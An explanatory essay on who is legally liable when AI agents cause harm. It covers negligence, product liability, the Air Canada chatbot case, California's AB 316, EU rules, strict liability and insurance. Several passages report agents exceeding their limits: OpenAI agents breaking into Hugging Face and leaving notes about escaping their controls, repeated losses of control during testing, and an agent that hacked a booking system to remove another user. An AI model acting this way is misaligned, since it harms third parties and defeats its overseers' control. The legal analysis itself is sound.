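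B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the harm. Suppose that limiting the agent's access would cost £150 a year and remove a 3% yearly chance of an £8,000 loss. The expected loss is £240 a year, so the firm was careless not to limit it. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be £80, so the firm would have behaved reasonably and the customer would bear the whole loss. Courts rarely have figures this precise, and companies that have test results seldom publish them.

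On causation, the firm will argue that it isn't responsible for what the burglar chose to do, but she can reply that alarm codes are confidential precisely because of the risk of theft. Without the burglary, she might have no negligence claim, because courts are often reluctant to compensate people for worry alone.

The product builder may be liable for failing to warn. In *Agentic AI Part II*, the US law firm FKKS expects claims that vendors did not properly disclose their agents' limitations and security risks. It also expects courts to look at how carefully companies chose their vendors, so a warning that the plumbing firm ignored could help the builder's case and hurt the plumbing firm's.

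A claim against the model developer is harder. The developer never saw this mailbox, and can point out that other companies wrote the instructions and set the permissions. The customer would have to show that a careful developer would have found and fixed the fault, and courts have not settled what careful training involves. The position paper *AI Agents & Liability* proposes using existing technical research to work out which harms are foreseeable and which precautions are reasonable. That could help her, since a developer would struggle to argue that a model confusing two similar names was unforeseeable.

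Product liability concerns the product rather than the conduct of the company that made it. In many US states, a customer who claims a design was defective must show that a safer one was feasible. Here that is easy, because ordinary software could have compared the recipient's address with the one in her record before sending an attachment. Her claim could still fail because courts have not always treated software as a product, and product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage. The supplier of a sound component also usually isn't liable for what another company builds with it, which protects the model developer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* summary describes a bill that would apply product liability law to AI systems, including claims for defective design and failure to warn.

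In agency law, an "agent" is a person who acts on behalf of another, which software is not. If a receptionist had carelessly sent the file, the firm would have had to pay even if it had trained and supervised her perfectly, because employers are liable for wrongs their employees commit at work. Software cannot commit a wrong. A court can treat the email as the firm's act, but the customer may still have to prove that the firm itself was careless. A firm could therefore reduce its liability for the same mistake by replacing its receptionist with an AI agent.

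Her contract with the firm probably requires it to work with reasonable care, which gives her another claim against the firm but none against companies she never dealt with. If the firm pays her, it can try to recover the money from the product builder, but software contracts often cap such claims, sometimes at what the customer paid in a year.

Data-protection law may be her best option for the leak itself. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, much of which Britain has kept, people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, and the firm has to prove that its security was appropriate.

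A court that finds several companies at fault can divide the damages among them. If it assigned half the fault to the plumbing firm, 40% to the builder and 10% to the developer, they would owe £3,000, £2,400 and £600. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility can be divided this way, and that a central dispute is whether companies should pay for all the harm their agents cause or only when they failed to take reasonable precautions. The customer will probably sue the plumbing firm first, because she knows its name and has a contract with it. Of the three companies, the firm has the least money and knows the least about the model.

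### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known case about a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said that a passenger could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada refused the refund because its actual policy did not allow applications after travel.

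Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

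The decision is sensible but carries limited weight. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The case also concerned a customer who relied on a false statement, whereas the plumbing firm's customer was harmed by the agent's actions without relying on anything. The tribunal also required a lack of reasonable care, so it did not make companies liable for every chatbot error.

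A German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check for themselves. It regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's own business activities. Disclaimers may therefore not protect companies much, at least in Germany.

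### Rules against blaming the machine

California has put the principle into a statute. AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute covers all three companies in the email case.

AB 316 removes one defence but does not make anyone automatically liable. The plumbing firm could still argue that it took reasonable care, that nobody could have foreseen the mistake, or that the product builder was more at fault. Foreseeability is likely to be the most contested argument, because "the agent did something we could not have predicted" is close to the defence that the statute prohibits. Courts will have to decide how much of that defence a firm can still raise by arguing that the mistake was unforeseeable.

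Srinivasan (2026) argues that AB 316 assumes a simple chain in which a developer builds a system, a deployer integrates it and a user directs it. Suppose the stranger also had an agent, and it persuaded the firm's agent to send the file. Two sets of companies would then have developed and used AI that contributed to the harm, and the statute doesn't specify how to divide liability between them. Srinivasan wants lawmakers to require ways of tracing such interactions before courts have to improvise.

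The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Andrew Ferguson, takes a similar view of autonomy. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he compared agents to tools. When a tool does what someone tells it to do, he said, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem* that Ferguson also objected to humanlike language about agents as a way of shielding companies, and said that audit trails "tell the real story". Ferguson thinks regulators should use existing law before Congress passes new laws.

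This is an enforcement stance rather than a court ruling. The FTC can sue companies for unfair or deceptive practices, but a judge would have to agree that an agent's behaviour was unfair or deceptive. The plumbing firm's customer cannot bring such a case herself. Ferguson has also taken a narrower view of the FTC's powers in the past. Two years earlier, he opposed an FTC order against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, and the agency cancelled that order in 2025.

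Comparing an agent to a tool works best when the agent does what someone asked. OpenAI told its agents to attack software in a test, and they attacked the wrong software. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* reports that Ferguson suggested developers should be liable in such cases. But nobody told the plumbing firm's agent to email a stranger. Treating that agent as a tool makes the firm and its suppliers the right defendants, but it doesn't determine which of them was careless.

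### The investigations of OpenAI

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has become the main test of how far existing US law reaches. By early December it had led to one known government lawsuit and several investigations, none of which had produced a finding that OpenAI broke the law.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September and then served a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, according to Duball in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. He sued the company on 16 November. The suit calls OpenAI a public nuisance, meaning its conduct unreasonably interferes with rights the public shares, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky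 ones.

The suit also alleges unfair and deceptive business practices. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the claim that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of every incident. OpenAI replies that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has identified, and points to its published reports and new safeguards.

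Bonta's claims depend on what OpenAI did and told the public, not on what the agents intended, so they fit agents much better than laws written for human hackers do. But a public nuisance is normally something like a polluted river, and OpenAI can argue that most of the danger here never reached the public. Even if Bonta wins, an order to change OpenAI's practices would not compensate Hugging Face.

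The FTC's investigation is at an earlier stage and covers several companies. In October, the agency demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand is more than 50 pages long and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, according to *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). The FTC also plans to make executives testify. Its interest in marketing suggests a possible deception case over whether the companies' safety promises were true.

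Other states have taken smaller steps:

- In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the break-in, including notes that an agent had left for itself about escaping its controls, as Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports.
- Alabama announced its own investigation of the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 August, in the Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).
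- Delaware had served a subpoena by 2 November, according to Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*. The state had approved OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company a year earlier.

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI on 10 September (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after staff detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, 2026). A Senate investigation can expose facts and lead to new laws, but it cannot make OpenAI pay anyone.

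### Crimes that need a guilty mind

Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an AI agent to get them into a fully booked fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else. A person who did that on purpose could face prosecution. But here the user wanted a place in a class, the developer wanted a helpful product, and the agent has no state of mind that the law recognises.

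The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally" access a computer without permission. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the law professor Paul Ohm raised the problem of applying this intent requirement to AI agents at a Senate hearing on rogue AI, and that it affects civil claims as well as prosecutions. Hugging Face might therefore struggle to use the statute that best fits its case. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil expects cases in which an agent does what would be a crime if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Stanciuc (2026) quotes him in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, which reports that the White House prefers lawsuits to new rules.

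Weil's warning is right about many crimes but too broad if it covers every lawsuit, because negligence does not require intent. A company that left an agent running after several warnings could be negligent even if it never intended a break-in. Prosecutors might also argue that managers knew what would happen, but that is hard to prove about one person, especially when warnings did not reach everyone.

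Claims against model developers are the other weak area. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for these companies. In the email case, a claim against the developer would be hard because the customer has no contract with it, does not know how it tested the model, and has to deal with two other companies that changed how the model behaved. If the model is open-source, she may not be able to find out who modified it. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, is more confident about everyday errors. Chesterman (2026) says in *They can book trips and manage work projects* that the law can deal with many of the mistakes agents make, and that harder questions arise when people lose control.

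Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, likewise thinks AI is less disruptive to tort law (the law of compensation for wrongs) than people assume. That seems right for the plumbing firm, because a court can judge whether giving an agent an entire mailbox was reasonable without any new theory of machines. It is less convincing for a developer whose model is used by thousands of companies in ways the developer never sees.

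### The rules in the European Union

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to include a stop button and to design the systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, remain aware of automation bias, and ignore or reverse the output. The EU has postponed this duty to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in education or the courts, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of products like medical devices.

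The plumbing firm's agent is probably not high-risk, but it could become so if the firm let it assign jobs to plumbers based on their past behaviour, which the Act lists as a high-risk use in employment. A general agent could start doing this after one new instruction, and the owner might not realise that the firm's legal duties had changed. The Act also relies on suppliers passing on information, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents make it harder for each company in the chain to know what the others know.

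Breaking Article 14 can lead to a fine, but the Act does not give victims a right to compensation. They have to seek it under national law and the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into their own law by 9 December 2026. The directive applies to products that go on the market after that date.

The directive treats software as a product and the company that develops an AI system as its manufacturer. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, which could include a model developer. A victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her damage, but does not have to prove carelessness. If a company refuses to hand over relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective until the company shows otherwise. A court can make the same presumption when the technology is so complex that proof is excessively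 difficult. The court can also consider a product's ability to keep learning after it is sold.

These rules largely solve the problem of getting evidence from a developer. But they do not help with the leaked file, because the directive covers death, injury, damaged property and the loss of private data, not a breach of privacy by itself. If a faulty agent on the customer's own computer had deleted her family photos, she could claim the cost of recovering them. If a missed visit left the baby seriously ill from the cold, the family could sue the product builder, and perhaps the model developer.

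The directive also compensates only individuals, not companies like Hugging Face, and it would not normally cover a model that has never left its developer's test environment. A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in other kinds of claims, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, amid renewed calls for liability rules after the summer's incidents.

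### Strict liability

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it took reasonable care. Aguirre would apply this standard to developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Representative Lori Trahan has published a draft bill that would make AI developers strictly liable for harm. A bill from Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy would require only reasonable limits on models' hacking abilities.

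The best argument for strict liability is that it affects whether companies use an agent at all, as well as how carefully they use it. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails a year and one in 5,000 goes to the wrong person, costing a customer £3,000 on average. The agent saves the firm £4,000 a year but causes £6,000 of harm. If the firm has taken reasonable care, it isn't liable under negligence law, so it has no financial reason to stop. Under strict liability, it would pay £6,000 to save £4,000, so it would switch the agent off or find a better one.

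Raising liability with autonomy makes sense, because customers depend more on the company when nobody checks the agent's work. But someone has to measure the autonomy, and the same agent can get different ratings on different researchers' scales. Companies could also exploit a rule that lowered liability for human approval by hiring clerks to approve everything without checking it. The company would pay less and the clerks could easily be blamed for the agent's mistakes, but customers would be no safer. Any reduction for approval would have to depend on evidence that the reviewers catch mistakes, such as how many deliberately planted errors they find.

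It also matters which company pays. The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would hold whoever runs the model responsible, so companies could not escape liability by using someone else's open-source model. This rule is simple, but the plumbing firm rents a model that runs on another company's computers. Liability could then fall on a cloud provider that knows nothing about the mailbox, while the firm that opened the mailbox pays nothing. The customer would be better protected if every company in the chain were liable to her and they could recover from each other afterwards.

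### Judging the agent by its conduct

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that because AI programs have no intentions, a law that depends on intention could leave the people who use them free of liability. They would instead hold the people and companies behind the AI to objective standards, which measure conduct against what a reasonable person would have done or treat someone as having intended the foreseeable results of an act.

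This would remove the odd advantage a firm gets from replacing its receptionist with an AI agent. A court would ask whether a reasonable receptionist would have emailed the file to that address. If not, the firm would pay, and the customer would not need to find out how the model works.

The difficulty is deciding whether to compare an agent with a human worker on a single act or on its whole record. An agent might send half as many wrong emails as a receptionist and still make a mistake that no receptionist would. If courts judge each email separately, the firm pays for that mistake even though its customers are safer overall. If they judge the agent's whole record, the customer harmed by the mistake gets nothing. Judging the single act seems better for compensation, because the firm can still profit from having fewer mistakes to pay for.

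Objective standards are less suitable for serious crimes. Nobody should go to prison for hacking just because an agent guessed a password while booking a fitness class. A better criminal rule would punish people for their own conduct, such as running an agent after learning that it breaks into other systems.

### Dogs and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center have based a proposal on medieval English animal law. According to Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, the proposal sorts AI systems by the risk they pose and by whether someone can be held accountable for them.

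| | Someone is accountable | Nobody is clearly accountable |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | "Pomeranian": a city's advice chatbot, whose owner must correct mistakes and compensate people | "Fox": an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and changed, which the law mostly tolerates |
| **High risk** | "Pit bull": a system that helps to prioritise emergency patients, which needs closer regulation | "Wolf": a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

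People in medieval England hunted down wolves, which had no owners. Regulators have a similar reason to act against dangerous AI systems with no owner before they cause harm, since there will be nobody to sue afterwards. The law on dogs suggests how an owner's duty can grow. Under the traditional common law, a dog's owner became strictly liable once they knew the dog was dangerous. The builder of an AI product could similarly become strictly liable for leaked files after the first leak it learns about.

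The categories are harder to apply to a real case. Farrar describes the Hugging Face break-in as one version of the wolf scenario, but those agents had an obvious owner, OpenAI. They might have counted as wolves for a while if the term means agents that have stopped responding to their owner, but never if it means agents with no owner. The proposal needs the second meaning, because under the first a company could escape liability by losing control of its agent. The plumbing firm's agent would probably start as a Pomeranian, but access to a mailbox containing alarm codes would make it closer to a pit bull.

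### Insurance and legal personhood

A right to £6,000 is worth little if the firm that owes it has no money. Compulsory insurance, which most countries already have for cars, would ensure that victims get paid. Insurers could also charge less for agents with narrow permissions and good records, which would give small firms a reason to adopt such agents.

Agents are harder to insure than cars because one fault can affect thousands of them at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a £20,000 claim in a year. It expects to pay £2 million, and if the claims are independent, the total will nearly always be between £1.6 million and £2.4 million. But if all the firms use the same model, and there is a 1% chance that an update makes every agent fail, the insurer still expects to pay £2 million on average but would owe £200 million in a bad year. Insurers would need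 large reserves or a government guarantee. They might also exclude such failures from their policies, leaving customers without cover when the firms were most likely to go bankrupt.

Legal personhood would make the agent itself liable. Companies are already legal persons, and the European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the EU consider a similar status for the most sophisticated robots. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter, and the European Commission never proposed it.

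Making agents legal persons is the weakest of these proposals at present. An agent can pay damages only from money that somebody has given it, so a company could give each agent £100 and avoid paying the rest. It is also unclear who the legal person would be when 1,200 copies of a model work together, or whether a new version would inherit the old one's debts. Compulsory insurance for every agent would get victims paid, but the same insurance could cover the company's liability without making the agent a person.

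### Naming a responsible company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 shows that when a task is well defined, the law can set a safety standard for it and name who is responsible. Regulators must authorise a car for particular places and conditions before it can legally drive itself. They must be satisfied that it drives safely and legally, under safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A named company, the "authorised self-driving entity", must be responsible for how each authorised car drives.

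While the car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat can't be prosecuted for how it drives, but can be for other things, such as unbelted children. If the car needs the person to take over, it issues a "transition demand", and the person becomes responsible again when the time allowed for taking over runs out. If the car has no such person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Berlin think tank interface calls the Act a useful parallel for AI agents because it shifts liability from the occupant to the manufacturer or software developer.

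Under a 2018 law, the insurer pays the victim first and can later recover the money from whoever was at fault. The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for the responsible company to give false safety information or withhold it. This avoids the problem of intent, because the crime is what the company told the regulator, not what the car did. The government plans to implement the main scheme fully in the second half of 2027.

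The table compares this arrangement with two versions of the plumbing firm's agent.

| | Self-driving car | Agent that only moves visits | Agent with the whole mailbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Driving in approved places and conditions | Moving routine visits within a week | Whatever arrives by email |
| Standard | A careful and competent driver | The office manager's own error rate | A different one for every kind of request |
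| Company that answers | The authorised entity | The product builder, if it agrees | Disputed after the harm |
| When responsibility returns to a person | After a transition demand | When the agent refers an urgent visit | At no clear point |

Companies could copy part of this by contract, without a new Act of Parliament. The product builder could promise to pay for any mistake the agent makes while moving routine visits, since it can test that task thousands of times and estimate the cost. The plumbing firm would remain liable for urgent visits and for any permission it added. The builder would be foolish to make the same promise about an agent with full access to the mailbox, because it would have no idea what the mistakes might cost.
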